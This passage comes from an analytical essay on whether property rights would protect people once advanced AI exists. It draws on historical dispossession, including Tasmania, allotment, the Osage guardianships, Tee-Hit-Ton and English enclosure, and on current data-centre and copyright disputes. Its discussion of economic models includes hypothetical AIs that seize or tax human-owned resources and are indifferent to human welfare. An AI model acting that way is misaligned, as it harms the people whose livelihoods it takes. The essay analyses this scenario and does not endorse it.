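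In the interview Assadi also tells a story about the Mongols, who considered killing the people of northern China and turning their fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the khan to spare them because they could pay taxes in silver, silk and grain. Assadi attributes the story to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from Chinese accounts of Yelü Chucai's life. In all these cases the conquered could provide something the conquerors could not easily get without them, so none of the cases tests the claim that the strong will protect people who are useless to them.

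Tasmania comes closer, and Assadi calls it the most plausible case of a total expropriation that served the takers' interests. Assadi explains that the Tasmanians, cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, had lost most of their technology and had no authorities Europeans could negotiate with. The survivors went to a penal colony, which Assadi calls "Baffin Island" in the interview, and more or less died out.

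Several details are wrong. Baffin Island is in Arctic Canada. The colonial government sent about 200 Tasmanians to Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, where most of them lived at a settlement called Wybalenna. They were exiles, not convicts. Most of them died there, many from respiratory disease, and in 1847 the government moved the 47 survivors to Oyster Cove, near Hobart.

The Aboriginal Tasmanians survived. Today's community descends from women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands and from others such as Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna and recorded songs in her language around 1900. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. People dispute who belongs, but the usual test is ancestry, self-identification and acceptance by the community, so the genetic evidence Assadi cites does not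 settle the dispute. Since 1995 the state has returned several pieces of land, including Wybalenna and most of Cape Barren Island.

Negotiation was also possible. During the Black War of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists. In 1830 the governor sent over 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive them out, but the men captured only two. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, then travelled with Aboriginal companions to the remaining groups and persuaded them to stop fighting. In 1846 exiles at Wybalenna petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. The historian Henry Reynolds takes this agreement seriously and argues that the colonists broke it.

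The Tasmanians were modern humans, although Assadi's essay compares them to people of half a million years ago. They had kept the island's grasslands open by burning them, and sheep farmers wanted those grasslands. The Tasmanians' loss of technology doesn't explain much of their dispossession. Aboriginal people across the strait, in what is now Victoria, had not been isolated as the Tasmanians had, yet sheep farmers took nearly all their grassland within about 15 years of arriving in the 1830s. The more likely cause in both places is that settlers wanted the land and had little use for its owners.

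### Settlers and their own titles

Settlers who took Indigenous land mostly respected one another's land titles. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, many of them bribed, sold about 35 million acres in what are now Alabama and Mississippi to land companies for $500,000. The next legislature cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers who had acted in good faith. Creek, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Cherokee people were living on most of this land and had no part in the case.

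Investors made the same distinction. The British put large sums into American canals and state bonds in the 1830s, even as the United States broke treaties with Indigenous nations and carried out Indian removal. They largely stopped investing in the early 1840s because several states had stopped paying interest on their bonds.

This refutes Assadi's second step if that step means that any large seizure makes every owner feel unsafe. Assadi could accept this and reply that Indigenous nations were never inside the settlers' property system, as Assadi says of Tasmania. Assadi also partly blames the Cherokee removal on racism. The claim would then be that a group is safe once it shares a legal system with the strong. Most of the claims brought by Mexican landowners in California succeeded, which gives this some support. But Māori lost most of their land while they were British subjects, which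 is evidence against it.

People can also lose the protection of a property system after years of having it. German firms owned factories and patents in the United States under the same law as everyone else until the two countries went to war in 1917. The American government then seized German property and sold much of it, including Bayer's American business. American owners stayed confident in their own titles because the seizures were based on nationality. A country whose firms owned most of the world's advanced AI would have an obvious way to draw the same distinction, and it would exclude most of humanity.

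Most people with a house or a savings account already hold it under a property system that AI firms also depend on, which puts them in a much better position than the Cherokee were in. The system does not help people who own nothing, and it protects owners much better against open seizure than against a series of legal changes that each take too little to alarm anyone else.

### If the strong still want something

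Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, also propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. But they rely on the profits of trade to deter attacks. In their model, humans and AIs each get 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. With enforceable contracts, they can instead make small trades worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack.

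This result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before it, an endless series is worth 3,000 in total, which is less than the gain from attacking.

They also concede that the scheme fails if AIs have no use for human labour, since trade in resources alone would end once the resources had changed hands. Whether humans stay useful depends on what AIs are short of. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do the work itself and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Data centre owners are already short of energy, though for now they compete for it by paying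 more.

Human owners and their neighbours can already make contracts, so the proposed reform would add nothing between them. The outcome depends on whether the owners still want other people's work. The model has only two sides, humans and AIs, and competition among AIs plays no part in keeping the peace. It also assumes gradual progress. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, because a sudden jump in power would change the payoffs. They think granting rights would make no difference if the first AI considered for them were already powerful enough to need nothing from people.

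In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025; not the Thompson who replied to Restrepo) drops the assumption that people can defend themselves. His AI wants zinc that humans own and cares nothing for their welfare. If a government can punish theft without unbearable losses, the AI buys the zinc. If nobody can punish theft but people can move their production to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only part of the zinc so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, it may still tax them rather than take everything, because people who lose everything stop producing.

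Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *t* what it could get every year from a tax. The AI values each year's income at a fraction *δ* of the year before. It taxes if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *t*.

If taking everything yields 100 at once and 10 a year afterwards, while a tax yields 40 a year, the AI prefers the tax if its discount factor *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they don't have to die.

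The result depends on *s* being smaller than *t*, which means that the victims' work must be hard to replace. This was true of Chinese farmers under the Mongols but not of the prairies' previous owners, because settlers produced more marketable grain from the land than anyone could have collected from those owners in tax. If *s* is at least as large as *t*, the inequality fails for every *δ* below 1, so the taker seizes the land however patient it is. Owners of AGI could work seized land with machines, which would put them in the settlers' position.

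In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and produce more only once the AI pays in advance. The idea comes from research on African producers who dealt with armed raiders this way before colonial rule. This strategy protects future output but not land, which exists whether or not anyone works it. Accepting credit can also put land at risk, as it did for the Choctaw, who had to pay their trading debts in land.

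Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if nobody can punish the AI, people cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. The model treats power as fixed in each case, so it reveals little about the effects of a sudden jump in power. In the model, rivals help only if people can take their wealth to them. Human owners of AI differ from Thompson's AI in all three respects. Governments can still punish them, which is the most important protection people have now. Some workers and savings can move to another country, but land cannot. Owners die and politicians face elections, so both have less reason than an undying AI to forgo what they could take today.

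## Legal redefinition of ownership

Legal redefinition means changing the rules of ownership so that property changes hands without open seizure. A family can lose its farm this way without anyone breaking the law. A legislature could decide that the family's kind of deed no longer proves ownership, or allow only one buyer, who would then set the price. It could also give somebody else control of the farm's income, tax the farm more than it earns, or stop the family from suing.

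Legal changes to ownership make property easier to take. Clerks and sheriffs do what soldiers would otherwise do, which lowers *C*, and judges who might have punished a seizure now enforce it, which lowers *P*. These changes also alarm other owners less than the open seizures Assadi has in mind.

### Allotment and property tax

The Dawes Act of 1887 changed how reservation land was owned and, later, how it was taxed. Until then a tribe usually held its reservation in common, and no member could sell any of it. The Act divided reservations into individual plots, usually 160, 80 or 40 acres, according to the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus*. The government called the remaining land surplus and offered it for sale.

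The new owners had some protection at first. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, the government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or lease it without federal approval and counties could not tax it. The owner then received a fee patent, which gave full ownership, including the right to sell and the duty to pay property tax. The Burke Act of 1906, quoted by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the Interior Secretary issue patents early to "competent and capable" owners. Officials issued some of these patents to people who did not want them.

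Many of these owners had land but little cash. If they fell behind on the tax, the county could foreclose and auction the farm. Others sold their land to pay debts, or were cheated by buyers. Indigenous people held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when allotment ended. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation attributes 27 million acres of the loss to the Burke Act and a similar law of 1908. Most of the other lost acres were surplus land. The National Library of Medicine puts the total loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres.

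White farmers paid the same tax, but it did more damage on reservations because the people taxed there had been living off their land without selling much of what it produced. An owner in that position can be self-sufficient and still lose the land over a small debt.

Congress ended allotment in 1934 but did not return the land. By then non-Indians had acquired more than two thirds of the acres allotted under the Act, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court confirmed in *County of Yakima v. Confederated Tribes and Bands of Yakima Nation* (1992) that a county may tax fee-patented reservation land even if the tribe owns it. In Minnesota, the Leech Lake Band and its members owned less than 5 percent of their reservation in 1977. The band began to buy land back, and in 1993 the county started taxing 21 of the parcels the band had recovered, which the Supreme Court also allowed.

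In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a county cannot keep more from a tax sale than the owner owes. Geraldine Tyler, aged 94, owed about $15,000 in tax, interest and penalties on a flat in Minneapolis. Hennepin County took the flat, sold it for $40,000 and kept the extra $25,000. Under the ruling, an owner who cannot pay still loses the home but is entitled to its value above the debt.

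### The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation

The Kiowa and Comanche, later joined by the Apache, shared a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Under an 1867 treaty, no sale of the land they held in common was valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) describes how Congress bypassed this requirement.

In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to divide the reservation and sell the surplus, about 2.15 million acres of farming and grazing land, for $2 million. The government's agent on the reservation certified that there were 562 adult men, so 456 signatures would have been enough. But a payment roll from early 1893 listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. The agreement also promised land to several outsiders, including the agent. Many signers said interpreters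 had misled them, for example by telling them the price was $2.50 an acre.

In 1899 a council attended by 571 men asked Congress not to approve the agreement. Congress approved an amended version in 1900, as the sixth section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Congress dropped the agent's land and set aside 480,000 acres of shared pasture, but did not ask the tribes to vote on the changes. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. On 6 August 1901, while the appeal was pending, the government opened the surplus land to settlers.

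The justices held that Congress could override the treaty and that courts had to presume it had acted in good faith, without deciding whether the signatures were too few or the interpreters had lied. They considered the sale "a mere change in the form of investment of Indian tribal property", since the tribes would have money in place of land. They said the tribes could ask Congress for help if the change had harmed them, but Oklahoma was still a territory without a voting member in Congress.

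The three tribes therefore kept a treaty right that no court would enforce against the government. The Cherokee had at least won a ruling in 1832, though the president did not act on it.

### Guardians for the Osage

The Osage negotiated a much better title. They had bought their reservation in Oklahoma, and when they accepted allotment in 1906, they divided the surface but kept the oil, gas and other minerals as the property of the tribe. Each member received a share of the income, called a headright. The American Bar Association counts 2,226 of these shares. Oil companies sometimes paid a million dollars or more for a single lease, and by the early 1920s the Osage were, per head, the richest people in the world.

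Congress changed who could manage the money without changing the title. Under the 1906 law, adults needed a certificate of competency from the Interior Secretary before they could sell most of their land. A 1912 law gave Oklahoma's county courts power over the estates of Osages they judged incompetent, and the courts often appointed local lawyers and businessmen as guardians. The U.S. Congress (1921) later limited adults without a certificate to $1,000 a quarter and had officials invest the rest. It also declared all Osages citizens but specified that this did not affect federal control of tribal property.

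Ancestry partly determined who counted as competent. The 1921 law freed adults of less than half Indian ancestry to sell their allotments, regardless of how well they managed money. Another law, approved the same day, allowed the Secretary to lift restrictions on a Quapaw owner who was "as competent as the average white man" in business.

Rosa Lasley's case shows how little say an owner could have. Her guardian and the Interior Secretary fought over who would control her money, and neither proposed to let her do so. A county court had declared Lasley incompetent in 1919. By early 1922 about $9,000 of her income had built up, and the Secretary refused to pay it to the guardian unless he promised to put it in approved bonds or bank deposits. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1924 that the guardian was entitled to $1,000 a quarter, and that only the county court could control what he did with it.

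Guardians charged fees, lent money at high interest and sent their wards to shops that overcharged them. One government study estimated that by the end of 1924, $8 million had gone missing under about 600 guardians. Headrights could also pass to non-Osage heirs, so some people married Osages and killed them for the inheritance. The American Bar Association gives the FBI's count of 24 murders but notes evidence of hundreds. The National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders, Register of Guardians* describes how William Hale planned several of the killings and recruited a nephew who had married an Osage woman, Mollie Burkhart. In 1925 Congress gave the Interior Department more control over guardians and barred murderers from inheriting from their victims.

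The tribe still owns the minerals. Its members' losses in the 1920s are evidence that a secure title, great wealth and citizenship may not protect owners if someone else decides how they can use the income.

### Title that the government never recognised

The Tee-Hit-Ton, a clan of 60 to 70 Tlingit people in south-east Alaska, claimed more than 350,000 acres in and around the Tongass National Forest. In 1951 the government sold the timber on this land to a private company. The clan sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property.

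The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the clan in 1955, with three justices dissenting. It held that using land gave a tribe no property right unless Congress had recognised one, so the government could end the use without paying. It did not deny that the clan had long used the land or that it could sue. The ruling was a late application of the doctrine that European discovery had given the newcomers ownership. The dissenters thought Congress had recognised the clan's right in an 1884 law, which provided that Alaska's Indians should not be "disturbed in the possession" of land they used or claimed. The majority read that law as only a promise to leave matters as they were until Congress decided.

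A footnote to the ruling gives one reason the definition mattered so much to the government. In an earlier case, land worth $3 million had produced a claim for $14 million in interest. Government lawyers had warned that if unrecognised title counted as property, pending claims with interest would come to $9 billion, roughly an eighth of a year's federal spending. A government saves more by deciding that a claim is not property when more people have that claim.

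### Property that the taking creates

The Tee-Hit-Ton case raises an old puzzle about how settlers could steal land from Indigenous peoples who say that nobody can own the earth. Critics call these two claims contradictory. Nichols (2020), in *Theft Is Property!*, answers that in English-speaking settler countries the same process often turned land into property and took it from Indigenous peoples.

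Theft normally requires that somebody already owns the thing stolen. In what Nichols calls recursive dispossession, or "property-generating theft", the process that takes the land also creates the kind of ownership that is lost. A people has a relation to land that is not ownership in the settlers' sense. The settlers' law then gives them a title, but under conditions that let them do little with it except give it up. In retrospect, they appear to have been the original owners. On this account, they can object both to the theft and to the idea of land as something to buy and sell without contradicting themselves.

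Allotment fits this description closely. Before 1887 a Kiowa family had no plot that a bank could lend against or a county could auction. The fee patent created such a plot, which made it possible to lose the land in these ways. The theory fits less well where Indigenous people already had their own rules of ownership, as the Tlingit did for fishing places and hunting grounds. New property can also benefit its first owners, as the headright did when it made the Osage rich, though others later found ways to take the money. Nichols limits the argument to these settler countries and leaves others to extend it.

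The market for AI training data somewhat resembles settler dispossession. Almost nobody would have paid for old internet forum posts until AI firms wanted them. In 2024, Reddit reportedly licensed its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. The site's terms already gave Reddit the right to do this, so the people who wrote the posts had no part in the sale. The harm is much smaller than losing land, though, because the users still have their posts and did not lose their homes.

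### What owners of AI could change

Owners of AI need a legislature, a regulator or a court to rewrite property law, so their chances depend on how much influence they have and how many voters would lose from the change.

| Rule | Historical case | A change that could favour owners of AI | Main obstacle now |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as title | Tee-Hit-Ton timber | Free use of writing, voices or personal data | Courts already treat land, shares and copyrights as property |
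| Who may buy | The Crown's sole right to buy Indigenous land | Limits on who may buy advanced chips or models | Rival sellers and open-weight models |
| Who may manage | Osage guardians | Control of people's savings by AI-run managers | The law presumes that adults can manage their own money |
| What is taxed | Fee-patented allotments | Taxes based on what land is worth to a data centre | Homeowners vote |
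| Who may sue | *Lone Wolf* | Legal immunity for AI firms, or compulsory private arbitration | Courts, and lawyers who profit from lawsuits |

New kinds of property are the easiest to redefine, because few people have organised to defend them. Registered land is the hardest.

Rules about who may manage property deserve more attention than they get. The Quapaw law measured competence against the average white man. If courts measured it against an AI, nearly every human would fail. Nobody has proposed such a standard, and people may well gain by choosing to let an AI handle their savings. But the AI researcher Jan Kulveit has compared humans dealing with far abler AIs to five-year-olds, whose wants adults can easily change. He has suggested that strong legal protection of human minds may be the answer, though he allows that it might not work. Osage guardianship was also supposed to protect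 people, in that case from swindlers, and it suggests one reason such protection might fail, since guardians may gain from keeping their wards dependent.

### Power lines, zoning and books

Three current disputes involve changes of this kind, or older powers that work in a similar way.

Compulsory purchase for power lines is the closest parallel to settlers taking land. Usually a state commission first decides whether the public needs a line. If it approves, the utility can force owners to sell it an easement, a permanent right to use a strip of their land. In Maryland a company plans a 67-mile line through three counties, partly to meet demand from data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Many owners refused to let surveyors in, so the company sued them. In June 2025, before the state commission had decided whether to approve the line, a federal judge ordered the owners to allow the surveys.

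Owners in such cases get paid, and they can contest the need for the line before the commission and the price in court. The price is the land's market value, excluding any value the project adds. A farmer whose field is the only practical route could have demanded a large part of the project's profit in a voluntary sale, but compulsory purchase removes that bargaining power. Neighbours who will see the pylons generally get nothing. Compulsory purchase powers are much older than AI, and utilities also use them to supply towns and factories, so the cases are weak evidence that AI firms have changed the law and better evidence that they can get around an owner's refusal by working through a utility.

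Zoning disputes are about control over other people's land. In 2025 West Virginia barred counties and towns from applying their zoning, noise and lighting rules to data centres that the state approves. Under the same law, half the property tax from these data centres goes towards cutting the state's income tax, and 30 percent goes to the host county. The law benefits taxpayers across the state and lets landowners sell for data centres where local zoning might have prevented it, but it does not compensate neighbours for lost peace and quiet. In Tucker County, opponents of a gas-fired power plant meant for a data centre could appeal against its air-pollution permit, but the law left local officials no zoning decision to make.

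The neighbours have lost a way to refuse development on the field next door, though they have not lost property in the usual sense, because zoning never gave them title to the field. The state gives AI firms something valuable by removing this power, without paying anyone for it.

The use of books and other copyrighted work to train AI comes closest to a dispute over title. American law lets people copy a work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Judges decide case by case what that covers, and a broader interpretation reduces what an author owns.

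Courts have disagreed on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later another judge ruled for Meta, but only because the thirteen authors who sued had argued their case badly. The judge added that such training would often be illegal. In February 2025 a Delaware court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a rival search tool was not fair use. An appeals court agreed in September 2026, but distinguished the tool from generative AI.

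Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies of books, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Only books with a timely copyright registration qualified, and authors often had to split the money with publishers. People who had posted their writing online without registering it got nothing. They would have to register an American work before suing over it, and few could afford a lawsuit against a large firm. The registration requirement therefore excluded far more writers than any fair use ruling did.

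Organised copyright owners did better in Britain. In late 2024 the government favoured a rule that would let AI firms train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it, and ministers withdrew their support.

### Database entries and land taxes

In February 2026, Kulveit questioned the assumption, made in most economic models of a world with AGI, that property rights are secure. Kulveit argues that in practice, owning something often means that a state or company has a record of it in a database. That record is worth something only while a state has the force to back it, can detect violations, and is willing to act even against powerful people. Models that assume secure property rights therefore also assume a good deal about who governs.

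Restrepo writes in a footnote that people own land "just as we own labor." One objection is that an official can reassign land by editing a register, while a person's skills cannot be stolen.

Records of this kind can also protect owners. A registered deed would have put the Tee-Hit-Ton in a much stronger position, and anyone who wants to erase millions of entries today has to deal with the banks, insurers and courts that rely on them. But if the people who control a database cooperate, *C* is very low. In February 2022, without a court order, the Canadian government had banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to a protest by truck drivers. The banks released most of them within weeks, and two years later a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. The ruling supports the view that independent courts still matter, but it came long after the money would have been useful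 to the protesters.

Another worry is that taxes could force people to give up their property. Someone who doubted that property would protect humans asked online what would happen if AIs favoured very high land taxes. A flat could hold several hundred racks of computers, and its occupant could hardly match what those would earn. The question was about AIs acting for themselves, but human owners of AI might lobby for the same tax. They could defend it as fair, since many economists think taxing land does less harm than taxing work.

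In the earlier example with AI equal to 9,900 workers, an acre rents for 5, while a person farming one acre alone produces only 1. Suppose everyone owns an acre and the government taxes 80 percent of its rental value. The tax is 4, which nobody can pay by farming alone. An owner can still lease the acre for 5, pay the tax, earn 0.05 in wages and end up with 1.05, slightly more than before AI. But paying the tax requires dealing with the owners of AI, so the owner loses the freedom to refuse trade. At a tax of 100 percent, the owner keeps only the 0.05 in wages.

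If the government instead divides the revenue equally, each of the 100 people gets 4 back, which exactly covers the tax on one acre, and anyone who prefers to farm alone can. A high land tax could therefore support everyone or push them off their land, depending on who controls the money it raises.

One reply to the online question was that people could also own shares, which would rise in value as the economy grew and help pay the tax, but this helps only those who have shares. Another reply was that any group willing to tax useless owners out of existence would have to fear the same treatment later. This is Assadi's argument again, and it has the same weakness if the tax falls mainly on one kind of owner. Voters have also limited such taxes. In 1978, Californians whose bills had risen with house prices capped the property tax at 1 percent of a home's assessed value and limited increases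 in that value to 2 percent a year until the home is sold.

### Constitutions and organised owners

The strongest general reply is that redefinition is harder now than it was in 1903. Many constitutions require payment for property the state takes, and owners are numerous and well organised. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) that a city could take homes for a private development, more than 40 states tightened their laws on compulsory purchase. But they mostly left utilities' powers unchanged, so the new laws do little for a farmer in the path of a power line.

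The constitutional protection of property is also narrower than it sounds. Lone Wolf and the Tee-Hit-Ton both lost even though the Fifth Amendment was in force. Judges decided in Lone Wolf's case that Congress could manage tribal property as it saw fit, and in the Tee-Hit-Ton case that the claim was not property at all. Judges today would certainly count a registered house or a company share as property, but they rarely treat a tax as a taking and often allow new rules that reduce a property's value. In Britain and New Zealand, Parliament can change property law with a simple majority.

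Compensation also replaces land with money, but the autarky guarantee depends on keeping the land. Nichols recounts how the United States admitted in 1980 that it had taken the Black Hills of South Dakota illegally and offered $120 million. The Lakota refused the money and still demand the land. Cash may be as good as land for someone who could live on dividends, but it is a poor substitute for people who want to be able to support themselves without the owners of AI, unless they can buy similar land elsewhere.

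Owners can sometimes get paid without constitutional protection. Alaska Natives had no such protection after the Tee-Hit-Ton decision, but they still got the 1971 settlement because oil companies wanted to build a pipeline quickly.

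## Erosion of fallback options

A group can lose its independence without anyone taking its property or changing the law. Its fallback, the living it could make without outsiders, can shrink even while it benefits from each trade. The autarky guarantee in trade theory allows this because the gains from each trade are defined relative to the group's fallback at the time, not its life before contact.

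Suppose a group trades with outsiders over three periods while its fallback declines.

| Period | Income if it refuses | Income if it trades | Gain from trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The group is right to accept every deal, but it ends up with 50, half of what it once made on its own. Trade even seems to become more valuable, because the group's gain over its fallback rises from 20 to 25 percent. Income from trade falls with the fallback because a lone buyer has to offer only a little more than the group could get by refusing. Competing buyers would have to offer more.

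Whether the group made a mistake depends on why its fallback shrank. If it would have shrunk anyway, trading was the better choice, because it brought in 255 over the three periods and refusing would have brought in 210. If trade caused the decline, refusing from the start would have kept the fallback at 100 and brought in 300. In that case, refusing is better for a group that values each period more than half as much as the one before. If a period lasts a generation, many groups may not be that patient.

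Members of a group may trade even when the group would do better to refuse, because each member gets all of the gain from their own trade but bears only a small share of the harm. Hunters around Hudson Bay faced this problem when higher fur prices led them to overhunt beaver.

### Four ways a fallback shrinks

A group can lose its fallback options when outsiders or its own members destroy a resource, as hunters destroyed the bison that fed the nations of the Great Plains. It can also lose them when somebody closes off a resource that still exists, when members lose the skills to use what they have, or when the people they used to trade with inside the group leave.

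The guarantee applies only if a group keeps its resources, which rules out cases where they are destroyed or closed off. It doesn't clearly rule out the loss of skills or partners, since the group may still have every acre and tool. These losses also compound. In the earlier economy of 100 workers and 100 acres, if the workers lost enough skills to be only as productive as 49 people, the fallback would fall from 100 to 70. If they then lost access to two thirds of the land, it would fall to about 40.

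Cuba shows how much an economy can depend on its trading partners. The United States had refused to trade with it since the early 1960s, so Cuba relied instead on the Soviet Union, which bought its sugar at generous prices and supplied cheap oil. That arrangement collapsed around 1990. Cuba still had all its land, but its economy shrank by about a third in three years, and many farmers went back to ploughing with oxen.

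### English enclosure

In settler colonies, the closing of land usually came with war, disease or racial laws, so its effect is hard to isolate. England, by contrast, enclosed its countryside without foreign conquest. In 1750, according to the Hoover Institution, more than a third of English parishes did not hold their land as private property in the modern sense. Farmers owned scattered strips in large open fields, and villagers grazed animals on common land. Enclosure consolidated this land into private farms.

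Originally, a whole parish could be enclosed only if every landowner agreed. Parliament then allowed the owners of three quarters of the land, by value, to petition for an act. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* notes that this let enclosure go ahead even if some residents opposed it. Because consent was weighted by value, a cottager with one small plot had almost no say, and a labourer without land had none.

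Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, measured the effects of enclosure as of about 1830. Parishes that chose to enclose probably differed from those that did not, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers therefore predicted each parish's chance of enclosing from how often Parliament had passed petitions from similar parishes nearby, since local members sat on the committees that checked the bills.

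By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent in parishes where the odds in Parliament decided whether enclosure happened, and these parishes had a lot to gain. Across all parishes, the average effect was 75 to 78 percent smaller, at roughly 10 percent. Enclosure also raised inequality in landholding by 22 points on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal holdings and 100 means that one person owns everything. The average parish stood at 74.

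Small landowners fared worse partly because enclosure was expensive, and those who could not borrow may have had to sell. In a 2023 brief for the Cato Institute, Heldring and colleagues cite earlier research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others. Enclosed parishes also lost more people to migration. Heldring and colleagues find that these migrants tended to go to industrial areas, mostly because they were nearby. The migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing, although Karl Marx had argued that enclosure drove country people into factory work.

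Historians disagree about how much labouring families lost when commons were enclosed. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, disputed the prevailing view that common rights meant little to these families. Humphries valued the rights at the prices paid for them or their products, and used the prices of similar goods where neither had been traded. Women and children did most of the grazing and gathering, so when a common closed, the whole family came to depend more on wages and on whoever earned them.

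The best-known right was pasture for a cow, which *The Bull Is Half the Herd* values at up to half of a male labourer's annual wage. Some villagers received land in exchange for their rights, but often too little. A cow gives milk only after calving, and a cottager with a small plot could hardly afford to keep a bull as well. According to the paper, many cow keepers ended up worse off even when they were given land.

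Employers knew that the commons gave labourers an alternative to working for them. Plymley, who surveyed farming in Shropshire in the early nineteenth century, complained that common land gave labourers "a sort of independence" and that men lost many days' work because of it. Humphries considers this attitude typical.

Shaw-Taylor (2001), in *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat*, examined who had held common rights in ten settlements in the south and east Midlands. Most labourers there had none before enclosure, so enclosure could not have made them dependent on wages. This is a serious objection to the idea that a typical labourer lost a cow. It is less relevant to gleaning, the gathering of grain left after the harvest, which could keep a hard-working family in bread through the winter. Ten settlements also cannot represent the whole country.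 The safest conclusion is that enclosure badly hurt small owners and labourers who used the commons, while many others had lost that fallback earlier or never had it.

Unlike the tenants in the Highland Clearances, some English commoners had legal rights and received some compensation for losing them. Families who used a common only by custom usually got nothing, because they did not appear in the records that determined compensation. People today have no title to affordable grid power either, so nobody would owe them compensation if data centres made electricity too expensive.

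### What a zone without AGI would need

Restrepo's proof relies on people being able to form a zone where they work as they did before AGI. A real zone would need land, power, machinery, working knowledge and enough members.

The Amish, a common example among people who think such zones are realistic, limit the technology they use but still trade with outsiders. The roughly 400,000 Amish in North America buy steel, engines and medicines and sell furniture and food. They also compete with outsiders for land. In northern Indiana, many Amish men work in factories that build recreational vehicles, partly because farmland has become so expensive. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean, are much closer to self-sufficient. They probably number no more than a few hundred, and the Indian government protects them by forbidding anyone to approach.

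Electricity would be easier to set up than to maintain. Solar panels last about 25 to 30 years, so a zone that bought enough in advance would have a generation to learn how to make replacements. It would also need wiring, batteries and spare parts, most of which wear out sooner.

Workers could also be priced out of using machinery. Suppose a person grows 5 potatoes a day by hand and 100 with a machine, while an AI grows 50,000 with the same machine. If AI firms compete for machines, the daily rent will rise to nearly 50,000 potatoes. The person cannot pay that and goes back to growing 5. This is a more extreme version of Trammell's example of owners turning machines into robots.

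Building more machines does not necessarily help people afford them. If AIs can multiply as fast as machines, each new machine also produces 50,000 when an AI uses it, so its rent stays too high. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* sets out the standard argument that the return on capital falls as capital becomes abundant, because each additional machine adds less than the one before. That model assumes a fixed number of workers, which does not hold if AIs do the work of people and owners can copy the AIs freely.

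There are several exceptions to this argument:

- People who own machines can live on the rent.
- Customers may pay extra for things because a human made them, as they already do for art and live performance.
- Shortages of electricity or robots could prevent AI firms from using every machine, and the rent would then be lower.
- A tool that an AI has no use for, such as an old hand plough, would stay cheap unless somebody wanted the metal.

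As with land, a zone would have to own its machines in common or ban members from renting them to outsiders. The ban would be hard to enforce when an owner could earn 500 times as much by breaking it.

The zone would also have to keep enough members. For example, a clinic that costs 100,000 a year to run might serve 1,000 families who pay 100 each. If an AI clinic outside the zone charges 60 and half the families switch, the rest have to pay 200 each to keep the first clinic open. Most of them then switch too, although they prefer human doctors, and the clinic closes. Every family that switched pays less than before. But if the AI clinic later raises its price to 150, the families cannot simply go back to paying 100, because the doctors have found other work and the equipment is gone.

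The Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell describes a similar leak in an economy where people sell services to one another because they prefer dealing with humans. They still spend some of their money on automated goods, so the human economy is "not a closed loop". Machines don't buy coffee from human baristas, so little of that money comes back as wages. If people have nothing else to sell, they will have to pay for automated goods with rent they collect or by selling assets. A zone could therefore lose the land and machinery it needs through its residents' everyday spending.

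### Skill loss among people who use AI

A zone can reproduce the old economy's output only if its members can still do the old jobs. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether people who use AI become worse at working without it. They found clear effects on learning but much weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have.

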